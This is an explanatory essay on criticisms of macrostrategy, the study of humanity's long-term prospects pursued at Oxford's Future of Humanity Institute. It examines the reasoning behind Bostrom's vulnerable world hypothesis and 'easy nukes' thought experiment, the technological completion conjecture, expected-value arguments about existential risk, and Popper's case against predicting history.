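# Objections to Macrostrategy: Criticism of Armchair Reasoning about Humanity's Long-Term Future, and the Replies

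## What macrostrategy is and how its arguments are built

Macrostrategy is the study of how long-term outcomes for humanity may depend on what people do now. Its questions include whether humanity will go extinct, whether machines will overtake human intelligence, and whether faster technological progress makes the distant future better or worse. The field developed at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group at the University of Oxford that the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005 with an initial three-year grant from the technology entrepreneur James Martin. FHI closed on 16 April 2024 after long friction with the university's philosophy faculty.

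Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist who joined in 2006 and stayed to the end, wrote the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024). According to the report, FHI began with three salaried researchers besides Bostrom and worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement. Just before the COVID-19 pandemic it had around 40 staff, and its focus had moved to artificial intelligence and to catastrophes that could end or cripple civilisation. Its senior researchers included Toby Ord, a computer scientist turned philosopher, and Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) brought the work to a wide public. The journalist Tom Ough interviewed many of the people involved. In *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, Ough (2025) quotes Bostrom as wanting recruits with brainpower and a willingness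 to work where there is "not yet a very clear methodology". The objections to macrostrategy start from this lack of a clear methodology.

Sandberg gives two definitions of macrostrategy. Bostrom's is the study of how humanity's long-term prospects may be linked to "present-day actions". Sandberg's own is the investigation of "which crucial considerations are shaping what is at stake" for humanity's future. The term came into use only in FHI's later years, though Sandberg traces the work back to a paper Bostrom published in 2003, before the institute existed. On either definition, macrostrategy depends on two ideas that Sandberg says FHI also rested on: that people can investigate such long-term outcomes with some rigour, and that doing so can yield insights relevant to decisions.

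Sandberg writes that finding out how far these two assumptions held was a major long-term focus of FHI. A critic who doubts that anyone can do macrostrategy is therefore raising a question FHI was already investigating, and the institute's existence and many publications do not settle it. Sandberg, who calls his report an epitaph and warns that it is not unbiased, leaves FHI's success to be judged in the future.

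A crucial consideration is an idea or fact that would overturn a plan, rather than just adjust it, if someone took it into account. In *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, a talk to a conference on effective altruism (the movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good), Bostrom (2014) gave the example of a hiker who is fine-tuning a route by compass and working out how much water to carry, then notices that the compass's magnet has come loose. All the adjustments made so far are worthless. For someone who wants to do as much good as possible, Bostrom defined a crucial consideration more exactly as one that radically changes the expected value of pursuing some broad aim. Expected value is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over the outcomes, so a one-in-a-hundred chance of saving 1,000 lives, with nothing gained otherwise, has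 an expected value of ten lives. Bostrom calls a series of crucial considerations, each reversing the conclusion drawn from the one before, a deliberation ladder.

Existential risk did more than any other concept to shape the field. Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), defines it as a risk that intelligent life from Earth will die out too early, or will permanently lose most of its potential for desirable development. Extinction is thus only one form of existential catastrophe. Humanity might also survive but stagnate permanently, reach its highest level of technology in an irreparably flawed way, or reach that level with good prospects and then ruin them.

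### What holds the arguments up

Macrostrategic arguments differ a good deal in their support, and an objection that damages one kind may leave another standing.

Some arguments start from an imagined case. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey, and he asks whether the urn also holds a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. For his example, he changes what happened in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. In Bostrom's version, Szilard finds that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of glass and a metal object. The story continues through failed attempts at secrecy and a ban on physics research to the ruin of cities. Bostrom then hypothesises that if technology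 keeps developing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely, unless the world leaves its present condition of limited policing, weak global governance and widely varying motives. He calls whether this is true an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Other arguments rest on a general conjecture about the course of history. The best known is the technological completion conjecture, which Bostrom (2009) put forward in *The Future of Humanity*. It holds that unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The reasoning is that general progress in instruments and understanding eventually makes even a neglected technology so easy that a tiny effort will produce it. Bostrom notes that the conjecture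 could fail if a capability were physically possible but too hard for any amount of effort, or if it were within reach but nobody ever developed it. If the conjecture holds, people who oppose a dangerous technology can change when it arrives and what arrives before it, but they cannot prevent it permanently. *Macrostrategy*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's EA Forum, lists the conjecture among the general hypotheses that the field assesses, along with the vulnerable world hypothesis and the "hinge of history" hypothesis, roughly the claim that people now alive have unusual influence over the long-term future.

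Expected-value calculations make existential risk look much more important than other problems. In his 2013 article, Bostrom supposes that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time. If a life lasts about a century, that makes 10⁹ × 10⁹ ÷ 10² = 10¹⁶ future lives. Someone who lowers the probability of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, then saves 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives in expectation, which is 100 million. Evidence from natural science can help estimate how long the Earth will stay habitable, but the population figure is an assumption. The reduction of 10⁻⁸ is also only supposed for the calculation, which does not show that any actual project would achieve it. FHI's researchers knew that such numbers were rough. Sandberg's defence is that when one factor exceeds another by many orders of magnitude, even large errors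 will not change which is bigger.

Setting a bound on a quantity is less demanding than estimating it. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) use the fact that *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years to limit the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes. If the yearly rate is a constant μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). At a rate of 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving 200,000 years is roughly one in a million, so they conclude that the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, the chance is about one in ten, which makes a lower rate likely but not certain. Only a species that has survived can make this calculation, which could bias the result. They modelled this effect, and in their simplest model the correction moves the bounds by less than a factor of two. It becomes severe only if a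 species needs a long and nearly fixed time to develop science, which they find implausible. Physics can also supply bounds. In what Drexler calls exploratory engineering, researchers use established physical and engineering principles to work out what a machine that nobody has yet built could do, which gives a minimum for what future technology could achieve.

Macrostrategists also judge whether more or less of something is desirable, leaving aside how anyone might bring the change about. Bostrom gave several examples in his 2014 talk. His best guess was that slower progress in computer hardware would be better, because faster computers would bring advanced AI sooner, with less time to prepare, and would let people build it with less understanding of what they were doing. He said this argument was not conclusive, since someone who expected a different catastrophe soon might prefer faster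 progress. He found it very difficult to say whether more economic growth was better, and reported that people who had thought hard about the question disagreed. Such judgements rest on weighing plausible effects, usually without figures.

Most conclusions that matter in practice need several of these at once. One example is the advice to put man-made dangers ahead of natural ones. In his article, Bostrom notes that humanity has a long record of surviving asteroids and volcanoes but no such record with new technologies, and infers that new technologies carry the great bulk of the risk. He reports 10 to 20 per cent as a fairly typical estimate of total existential risk this century, and concedes that such estimates "rely heavily on subjective judgment". The later work on the fossil record strengthens only the first step of this argument. A low ceiling on natural risk shows that man-made risk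 is greater only if there is a separate reason to think man-made risk exceeds that ceiling. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors cautiously speak of an "indirect and partial test", while Sandberg, summarising their result five years later, calls it a strong case.

### What "armchair" means

An armchair argument relies mainly on reflection, definitions and imagined cases, with little new observation or measurement. "Armchair" describes the source of evidence and is not an insult. Mathematicians prove theorems in much the same way, and reflection is enough to show that two assumptions contradict each other. Problems may arise when the conclusion is about what will happen in the world.

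The word also doesn't fit everything that FHI did. During the pandemic, its researchers contributed to a study, published in *Science* in 2021 with Jan Brauner as first author, that estimated how effective different government measures had been against COVID-19. David Manheim and Gregory Lewis compiled a dataset of accidents from 1975 to 2016 in which people were exposed to dangerous pathogens. Others surveyed AI researchers about when they expected machines to match human abilities. This is also empirical work, but it measures opinion, and Sandberg himself sees good reason to doubt that the answers are accurate forecasts. The fossil bound falls somewhere between armchair reasoning and empirical research. It involved no new fossil discoveries, but its conclusion would change if the dates of the known fossils changed.

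So the label applies to particular arguments, not to the institute. The quality of the pandemic statistics has no bearing on whether the urn of inventions is a good argument, or vice versa.

### Objecting to the method and objecting to the ethics

Much of the hostility to FHI and its allies is directed at longtermism, which is distinct from macrostrategy. *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) describes longtermism roughly as the belief that making the distant future go better is "a key moral priority of our time". Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defend a strong version, on which the most important feature of what people do today is its impact on the far future. Thornley's *Summary* of their paper separates two claims, one about the value of actions and the other about what people should do.

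A person can accept every forecast that macrostrategy has produced and still reject this ethics. Southan (2022), in *Summary of Andreas Mogensen, 'Staking our future'*, notes that philosophers disagree about whether adding worthwhile lives to the population is good in itself. Someone who thinks it is not can accept that there are 10¹⁶ possible people and still deny that their never existing would be a loss on that scale. Mogensen, in *Staking Our Future*, addresses the step from "this option is best" to "this is what we ought to do", which also does not depend on how forecasts are made.

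The reverse position is just as coherent. David Thorstad, a philosopher and one of the editors of *Essays on Longtermism*, takes it in the paper that Harris condenses in *Summary*. He grants that the future may be vastly valuable but disputes what follows from that. He argues that if existential risks are severe, reducing them is important but not overwhelmingly so, and that the case for reducing them is stronger when the risk is lower. People who survive this century must still survive the next, so if the danger stays high, averting one catastrophe secures only a short stretch of future. Thorstad's objection is to the model, and someone who cares about distant generations as much as Greaves and MacAskill do could agree with him.

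Some macrostrategy does not depend on longtermism. Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" defines devastation as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. Concern for people alive today is reason enough to want to avoid such an event.

Method and ethics are sometimes hard to separate. The definition of existential risk includes the word "desirable", so applying it requires some standard of what a good future would be. The calculation that yields 10⁸ lives depends on moral premises as well as factual ones. Bostrom lists the moral premises: lives usually have positive value, the values of separate lives add up, and a life's value does not depend on when it occurs or whether the person would have existed anyway. He does not defend these premises in the article, and calls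 them a simplified version of one important class of theories. Anyone who objects to the calculation has to say whether the fault lies in the moral premises or in the numbers.

Several of the method's main critics are close to the field. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp study existential risk, and object that the field developed around a single outlook. They call it the techno-utopian approach, and it combines transhumanism (the hope of transforming the human condition through technology), total utilitarianism (the more well-being in total, the better) and strong longtermism. Thorstad, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, looks for errors that have inflated estimates of the value of reducing such risk, starting with Bostrom's calculation. Masrani (2020), in *against longtermism*, attacks strong longtermism, as does Ben Chugg. Holden Karnofsky, another insider, helped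 found Open Philanthropy, which became FHI's most important funder, and he distrusts decisions that depend on a single chain of best guesses. There are five objections to the method: it relies on imagined cases and untestable conjectures; it assigns probabilities where there are no data; its conclusions depend on long chains of argument; too narrow a group does the reasoning; and its advice ignores the institutions that would have to follow it.

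## What a thought experiment can and cannot establish

A thought experiment is an imagined case used to draw a conclusion. Whether this is a sound way to argue depends on the conclusion.

A thought experiment can show that something is possible. If a writer can describe, without contradiction, a world in which the most destructive weapon is also the cheapest to make, nothing in the idea of technological progress rules that world out. This is a weak sense of possibility, because a story can be free of contradiction and still break the laws of physics.

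An imagined case can also refute a general claim. Many philosophers once defined knowledge as justified true belief. Suppose a woman looks at a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago, and so comes to believe the correct time. Her belief is true and she has good reason for it, but most people would deny that she knows what time it is. One such example (called a Gettier case, after the philosopher Edmund Gettier) is enough to refute the definition, even though the woman is fictional, because a definition has to fit every possible case. But an imagined case can't refute a claim about what actually happens, such as the claim that no terrorist group has ever had a nuclear weapon.

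Moral philosophers use imagined cases to isolate an intuition. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. The philosopher stipulates that both outcomes are certain, so any reluctance to divert the trolley must come from ethics rather than doubt about the facts.

Problems begin when a writer uses an imagined case to make an outcome seem likely. A forecast depends on how often such a case comes up in reality, and the story contains no information about that. The other uses of thought experiments don't depend on it. Added detail makes the problem worse, because each new event makes the story easier to picture but makes the whole of it less probable, or at best no more probable.

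### The vulnerable world hypothesis

"The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" is a good test because it contains traces of all four uses. Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn, and people cannot put a ball back because they cannot un-invent a technology. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He thinks the balls drawn so far have done far more good than harm, and he attributes the absence of a black one to luck rather than careful policy. European ocean-going ships came close to being a black ball for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia, but those peoples had not invented them.

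Bostrom's "easy nukes" story, about Szilard's battery-and-glass bomb, is supposed to show how much depended on that luck. It starts close to real history, since the actual Szilard asked colleagues not to publish and recruited Albert Einstein to write to President Roosevelt. In the story, Szilard's colleagues will not stay silent unless he explains why they should, and explaining spreads the secret. A ban on physics backfires because the students it throws out guess at the reason until some of them get it right. Scientists abroad make the same discovery. The authorities then try to confiscate glass and batteries, but both are too common, and extortionists, nihilists and people who just want to see what would happen destroy many cities.

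Bostrom then moves to a general hypothesis, which begins with a condition, "If technological development continues". He predicts that people will then sooner or later gain capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless the world has moved far enough away from what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition.

The semi-anarchic default condition is Bostrom's name for the present world order, which he defines by three features. States cannot monitor and intercept people reliably enough to make serious crime virtually impossible, even when more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes it. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake. Motives also vary widely: many people and states pursue what they see as their own interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation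 even if doing so greatly harmed them. Leaving this condition means changing at least one of these features. The definition therefore already contains the remedies Bostrom discusses, much more intensive surveillance and much stronger global governance.

Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability. "Easy nukes" is the model for Type-1, in which individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction. The danger depends on both how easy the destruction is and how much harm it does. Most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, but Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years if the same effort produced a pathogen that could kill billions from a single release.

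In Type-2a, the danger comes from powerful actors with a reason to attack. He imagines a Cold War in which submarines are easy to track and missile launches are hard to detect, so whichever superpower strikes first is left relatively unharmed. In Type-2b, many people each do slight damage for ordinary reasons such as money or convenience, as they might if greenhouse gases warmed the planet by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C. Type-0 covers accidents that would happen even to well-coordinated people, such as a physics experiment that unexpectedly converts the Earth into strange matter. A single vulnerability of any type would make the hypothesis true, so a critic who shows that nothing like easy nukes will ever exist has ruled out only some of the ways it could be true.

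### From possible to probable

The table sets out the Type-1 version of the argument step by step and separates what the story contributes from what must come from other sources.

| Step in the argument | What the easy-nukes story contributes | What the step still needs |
|---|---|---|
| A cheap, simple and hugely destructive technology is possible | The idea is coherent | Physics or biology showing that nature allows one |
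| If technological development continues, someone will find it | Nothing | The technological completion conjecture, or a substitute for it |
| Enough people would use it to devastate civilisation | A list of plausible motives | Evidence of how many people would try, and how many would succeed |
| Defences and narrower controls would fail | An assumption, since the ingredients are everywhere | Study of defences against particular technologies |
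| Devastation is therefore extremely likely, unless the semi-anarchic condition ends | Nothing further | All of the steps above |

The story is mostly about what would happen if the technology existed. A reader might conclude from it that devastation would then be 95 per cent likely. If the reader also thinks there is an even chance that such a technology will turn up, the risk from it is about 48 per cent. If the chance is one in a thousand, the risk is about 0.1 per cent. More detail about Szilard's predicament would not help the reader decide how likely the technology is.

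Easy nukes are physically impossible. As Bostrom says, a nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Easy nukes can therefore only be an analogy for something else, and the candidate he returns to most is biotechnology. Biologists would have to determine whether an amateur will ever be able to make a pathogen that kills hundreds of millions of people.

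In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Nick Bostrom says humanity was lucky that nuclear bombs turned out to be hard to build. This is fair in one sense, since Leo Szilard could not have known they would be when he thought of the chain reaction. But luck implies a real chance that they would be easy to build, and the size of that chance depends on what physicists of the time had reason to expect. The paper does not estimate it.

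The step about human motives is better supported, although it too depends on a number. Bostrom writes that it "almost follows from the law of large numbers" that many people would use easy nukes, provided that any randomly chosen person has some small but appreciable chance of wanting to. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the part of the apocalyptic residual that nothing can deter. In a world of 8 billion people, one in a million is 8,000. If each of them destroyed a city and killed a million people, 1,200 would be enough to reach his threshold for devastation, the death of 15 per cent of humanity. If the true proportion is one in a hundred million, there are only 80 such people, and the death toll is horrifying but well short of the threshold. The law of large numbers makes the count predictable once the proportion is known, but the proportion itself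 has to come from other evidence. Bostrom does have some. The cult Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons, and hackers have shut down city services for ransom, though he adds that far fewer people would use a nuclear weapon than would hack a city.

The urn can also make the hypothesis look more secure than it is. If the urn contains a black ball and people keep drawing, they will eventually draw it, but the dispute is over whether there is one. Past draws do not settle this. Suppose that every invention has the same small chance *p* of being a black ball, independently of the others. The chance that *n* inventions include no black ball is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 3 in 10,000, a run of 10,000 harmless inventions has a probability of about 5 per cent, and the next 10,000 will include a black ball with a probability of 95 per cent. If *p* is one in a million,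 the next 10,000 will include one with a probability of only 1 per cent. A run of 10,000 harmless inventions is about twenty times more likely under the lower value, but it cannot rule out the higher one.

Bostrom accepts that the simple urn is unrealistic. He suggests picturing balls whose texture gives a clue to their colour, and strings that tie some of them together, so that drawing one pulls out others. This picture is also more hopeful, because if people can sometimes feel that a ball is dangerous before they draw it, they can put off drawing it and work on protective inventions first.

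The best evidence in the paper comes from real events. In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations indicated that it would not, and the first test, in 1945, confirmed this. In 1954, American scientists calculated that the thermonuclear bomb in their Castle Bravo test would yield 6 megatons, with an uncertainty range of 4 to 8. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute to the reaction. A real mistake of this kind, unlike an invented one, is a reason to be wary of expert calculations about new technologies. Still, one success and one failure are not enough to estimate how often such calculations go wrong, and the failure concerned the size of an explosion, not the survival of life on Earth.

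### Whether people can judge such cases

Even the limited claim that easy nukes would ruin civilisation requires readers to judge what would happen in a very unfamiliar world. Philosophers have long disagreed about how well people make such judgments.

In *Intuition Pumps*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett gives that name to thought experiments such as Plato's cave and Descartes's evil demon. He remarks that the great and influential work in philosophy has been "technically full of holes but utterly memorable and vivid". If he is right, a thought experiment's fame is no guide to its soundness. *The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping* describes a test that Dennett recommends and took from Douglas Hofstadter, which is to "turn all the knobs", or change the details and see whether the intuition survives. In a good thought experiment, the intuition should survive changes that look irrelevant.

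Easy nukes does fairly well on this test. Replacing the battery and glass with other common materials doesn't change the verdict. Making the bomb harder to build does, as it should, and Bostrom varied the difficulty himself when he described the five-person team. But the verdict about the real future depends on how hard such weapons will be to build, which nobody knows.

Kathleen Wilkes made a different complaint, that thought experiments about personal identity leave the background undescribed. In a real experiment, scientists hold other conditions steady to see the effect of one variable. Someone who imagines a change in the laws of nature cannot assume that everything else stays the same. Bostrom runs into this problem in a footnote. If the climate were sensitive enough to carbon dioxide to produce his catastrophic warming, complex life, including humans, might never have evolved, because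 the air held roughly ten times as much of the gas in the Cambrian period as it does today. He suggests replacing carbon dioxide in the example with a gas that industry produces but nature hardly does. Easy nukes has a similar gap. Experimenters have been combining glass, metal and electricity since the Leyden jar of the 1740s, so in Bostrom's world somebody might well have blown up a city long before 1933.

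Beck, in *Transplant Thought-Experiments*, argues that Wilkes and others are mistaken to discount imagined brain transplants. A missing detail is harmless if filling it in would leave the verdict unchanged. Most of the missing physics in easy nukes is harmless for this reason, since the story is about how governments and scientists would cope. The missing politics is more serious, because Bostrom assumes that the ban leaks, that confiscation fails and that states have nothing better to try. A reader who expects people to leave the cities sooner, or to invent a detector, will reach a different ending, and the story gives no grounds for preferring Bostrom's.

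In 2011, Jakob Elster asked how outlandish an imaginary case may be. An outlandish case is a fair test of a moral principle that is claimed to hold in every possible situation, but it is a fair test of a forecast only if there is independent reason to think that the real world resembles the imagined one in the relevant respects.

The most radical critic is Edouard Machery. In *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds*, he reviews experiments in which people's verdicts varied with their demographic group or with how the case was presented. For example, the order in which people read trolley cases affects what they say about them. Machery argues that verdicts on most of the cases tested are unreliable and that the same is probably true of most other philosophical cases, so philosophers should suspend judgement about a case unless they know it to be an exception. The effects are rarely very large,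 he says, but they can add up. He suspects that certain "disturbing properties" make the verdicts unreliable: the cases are unusual, they separate features that normally go together, and they mix irrelevant detail with the point at issue.

Easy nukes fits this description well. It separates enormous destructive power from the money and expertise that usually accompany it, and its burning cities are a distracting detail. But Machery's argument concerns verdicts, such as whether an act is permissible or a belief counts as knowledge, whereas Bostrom wants readers to predict what people would do. Machery thinks ordinary judgements about merely possible situations are typically reliable. His argument gives reason for caution about using imagined cases to isolate moral intuitions, but it bears on forecasts only indirectly.

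Two papers also dispute the argument on its own terms. *Are Gettier cases disturbing?* defends judgements about Gettier cases as reliable, and questions whether findings about the cases used in experiments extend to other cases. *Experimental Philosophy Without Intuitions* denies that a case's being unusual makes judgements about it unreliable. For example, very few people have seen a grand piano fall from a hot-air balloon, but everyone knows roughly what would happen.

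The Oxford logician Timothy Williamson gives the most thorough defence of imagined cases in *Armchair Philosophy* (2019). He argues that a verdict on a thought experiment is a judgement about what would be true if things were different. People make such judgements all the time, and he thinks they need to be fairly reliable at them because choosing between options requires comparing what would follow from each. He also reports that most of the early findings of ethnic and gender bias in these verdicts have not held up under better experimental methods. He concedes that a verdict everyone agreed on could still be wrong, because everyone might share an innate bias.

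One of Williamson's own examples illustrates a limit of this defence. It is easy to judge whether a person would see a tree a few metres away, but harder as the distance grows. Judging what would happen to a whole society in the years after an unprecedented discovery is like judging whether someone would see a very distant tree. People also learn to predict what a light switch does by flicking it and being wrong, but nobody has had such practice at predicting the collapse of civilisation.

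In a shorter statement of his view, Williamson distinguishes two uses of imagination. Wild, arbitrary imagining can alert people to "dangers and opportunities we might otherwise have missed", while imagining within the tight limits of what people already know produces knowledge. The philosopher Amy Kind holds a similar view. In a passage quoted by Stuart (2020), in *Productive Anarchy of Scientific Imagination*, she compares imagination that respects the known facts to scientific experimentation, and says that if people proceed cautiously, the resulting beliefs will "usually be justified". Boardman and Schoonen, in *Core Imagination*, also defend imagination as a source of knowledge, but specifically knowledge of everyday possibilities.

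By these standards, the beginning of the easy-nukes story is well supported. The secret would have been hard to keep, because it was hard to keep in reality. The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years after the United States used one, and without its spies it would have needed at most another year or two. By the time the government is executing people for possessing glass, hardly any known facts constrain the plot, so this part of the story can only alert readers to a possibility.

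Williamson also points out that scientists often study simplified systems that do not exist. To understand why species tend to have two sexes, a biologist can set rules for reproduction with three and calculate what goes wrong. Macrostrategists could improve the easy nukes thought experiment in the same way, by setting explicit rules for how fast secrets leak, how many people turn destructive and how quickly defences improve. The model would not show that the technology is coming, but readers could see which assumptions the result depends on.

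### A map or a recommendation

Bostrom's defenders can reply that much of this criticism does not apply, because the hypothesis is conditional and the paper only describes possibilities. The text supports this reply well. Bostrom says that arguing for the truth of the hypothesis is not his main aim, and that it is valuable because it helps to "surface important considerations and possibilities". He does not judge whether stronger surveillance and global governance would be good overall, and admits that he says almost nothing about their dangers.

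Bostrom's main protection is that he doesn't assert the hypothesis. Its conditional form protects him little, because the condition is that technological development continues, which nearly everybody expects, and Bostrom himself calls stopping it unrealistic. Asserting the hypothesis would therefore be close to making an unconditional prediction about the world as it is now governed.

But he is not entirely neutral, because his warning against confidence that the hypothesis is false is itself a weak claim about its probability. He also says that the hypothesis gives a reason for more policing and global governance whose strength is roughly proportional to the probability that it is true. This is sensible, but it means that nobody can tell from the paper how strong the reason is. A reader might reply that even a tiny probability is enough when the stakes are this high, but that reply raises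 the puzzle known as Pascal's mugging.

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) reject the idea that Bostrom's paper is harmless speculation. They note that it appeared in a policy journal, not a philosophy journal, and listed policy implications. Bostrom then presented the argument in a TED talk with more than 2.5 million views, on Sam Harris's podcast and in the magazine *Aeon*. They take this as a sign that he did not intend "an innocuous thought experiment". They also see in the paper a willingness to consider, and even justify, measures that people would normally find unconscionable.

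Where a paper appears has no bearing on whether its hypothesis is true. The talk and the podcast are weak evidence that Bostrom wants worldwide surveillance, since a person can publicise a question as energetically as a proposal. The policy implications are stronger evidence. One is that civilisation "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance" to have a general capacity to deal with inventions that put mass destruction within everyone's reach. In a discussion of the essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, one participant thought that the essay did not really disagree with Bostrom. Someone replied by quoting this passage and arguing that, if such inventions are possible, surveillance is something Bostrom "explicitly advocates". That overstates his position, since he is describing what complete protection would require and leaves open whether it would be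 worth the drawbacks. But Cremer and Kemp are right that this is more than philosophy for its own sake. Bostrom also argues that such a system might have to be in place before the danger is visible, and a policymaker who hears that needs to know how likely the danger is.

The policymaker could check the case for some of Bostrom's other suggestions, such as background checks for staff in certain biological laboratories and having a small number of closely monitored companies synthesise DNA for everyone else. That case rests on what biotechnology can do now or may soon be able to do, and it would be just as strong without the urn thought experiment.

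## Whether claims about the far future can be tested

*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* points out that no statistical analysis can settle whether Bostrom's urn contains a black ball until someone draws one or the urn is empty. Critics make similar complaints about macrostrategy as a whole. They usually appeal to the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a scientific claim must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. For example, a single black swan would contradict the claim that all swans are white.

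People who call a claim untestable may mean that no possible observation could refute it, which is a defect in the claim itself. They may mean that the decisive observation will come too late to guide action. Or they may mean only that nobody has checked, which researchers can fix.

Having to wait a long time to test a forecast is often less of a problem than it sounds. A forecast that nobody can check in time is suspect only if nothing it is based on has passed a test either. Masrani (2021), in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, mentions a forecast that two moons of Uranus, Cressida and Desdemona, will collide in about a million years. Nobody alive today will see whether this is right, but it follows from a theory of gravity that has passed many tests.

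### The technological completion conjecture

According to Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, humanity will eventually gain every important basic capability that technology allows, unless research effectively stops. Bostrom compares research to pouring sand into a large box. The sand piles up first where people pour it, but if they keep pouring, it eventually fills the whole box.

The conjecture would be false if some capability that physics allows stayed out of reach forever, but it is hard to see how anyone could find this out. Suppose that in the year 3000 doctors still cannot stop people from ageing. A defender of the conjecture could say that it sets no deadline and the treatment will come later, that stopping ageing must be physically impossible, or that it was never a "basic" capability. If research had dwindled by then, the defender could also say that efforts had effectively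 ceased, so the "if" clause no longer held. Even human extinction would not refute the conjecture, because it would end research and the "if" clause would again not hold.

The conjecture is hard to test mainly because it sets no deadline. It holds that for every capability *c* of the right kind, there is some time *t* by which humanity has *c*. Refuting this by observation would require watching for all future time and never seeing some capability arrive. A proof might be more practical. If computer scientists proved that finding the design for some possible machine would take longer than the stars will burn, they would have a strong candidate for an exception.

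So observation cannot refute the completion conjecture, which is a worse problem than being hard to test in time. The conjecture may still be true. Observation cannot refute "Everyone dies eventually" either, since a very old person who is still alive may die tomorrow, yet nobody doubts it. But that claim is supported by another with a time limit, that nobody lives to 130, which one verified 130-year-old would refute. The completion conjecture needs similar support. One example would be the claim that somebody builds a valuable device within 200 years of engineers showing it to be physically possible, unless research spending falls. Historians could check that against past inventions.

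Changing the wording does not solve the problem. Bostrom first offers a milder version, on which "most" such capabilities will probably arrive in the long run. This is easier to believe but even harder to refute, because one exception would no longer count against it. The EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture*, an encyclopedia entry, extends the claim to all technological capabilities that the laws of physics allow. A defender can then no longer dismiss an exception as unimportant, but the claim becomes very hard to believe, because physics allows machines that probably nobody will ever build, such as one that knits a scarf for every lamp post in Belgium.

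The conjecture is also of limited use to policymakers because it gives no date. A government considering restrictions on a dangerous technology wants to know whether they would delay it by ten years or a thousand, and the conjecture is compatible with both. Bostrom says that the consequences may depend on the order in which technologies arrive, and that having a capability does not mean using it. Anyone who wants to base policy on the conjecture therefore has to add estimates of timing, which can turn out wrong within a lifetime.

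### Popper's argument and the replies

Popper also had a more ambitious objection, that the future course of history is unpredictable in principle. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he attacked the belief that the main aim of social science is to predict history by discovering its laws or trends. He dedicated the book to the victims of the fascist and communist belief in laws of historical destiny. His argument, which Masrani quotes in full, has five steps:

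1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore, nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore, no science of history can match theoretical physics and serve as a basis for prediction.
5. Therefore, historicism has an impossible aim.

Masrani uses this argument against FHI, saying that its scholars insist on trying to do what Popper proved impossible. He recommends an essay by Ben Chugg as a more hopeful alternative to agonising over unforeseeable consequences.

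The first premise is hard to deny. Popper called the second premise the decisive step and thought it convincing in itself, because people cannot anticipate today what they will know only tomorrow. Masrani illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. Someone in the Stone Age who predicted the invention of the wheel would have to explain what a wheel is, and would invent it by explaining it.

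The wheel is a convenient example because a good description of one is nearly enough to make one, which is not true of most technology. Leonardo da Vinci drew flying machines but could not build one that flew. People can also predict that they will learn something without knowing what it is. When the Human Genome Project began in 1990, its planners expected to have the sequence of human DNA within 15 years. They essentially had it in 13, although nobody in 1990 could have written it out. Popper's second premise is therefore true of the content of discoveries, but not of everything about future knowledge. MacIntyre limits his own point to radically new concepts.

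The third step follows only for the parts of history that depend on future knowledge people cannot predict. Popper accepted this. He wrote that his argument applies to history only so far as the growth of knowledge may influence it, and that it does not rule out predicting that certain developments will take place under certain conditions.

Some macrostrategy resembles the historicism that Popper attacked. Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, for example, implies that the capabilities humanity ends up with do not depend on the path research takes in the short term. But Popper's complaint was that historicists cannot imagine their favourite trend stopping, and Bostrom makes his conjecture conditional on scientific and technological development not effectively ceasing.

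Masrani's comparison works less well for Toby Ord. In *The Precipice*, Ord wants humanity first to make itself safe, then to reflect at length on which future would be best, and then to pursue it. Masrani likens this to communism's final stage, which believers felt a duty to hasten because they thought it inevitable. But Ord proposes a plan without predicting that it will succeed, and his book is about the danger that humanity will never get that far. His remark that "the rest can wait" may be bad ethics, but Popper's argument is irrelevant to that question.

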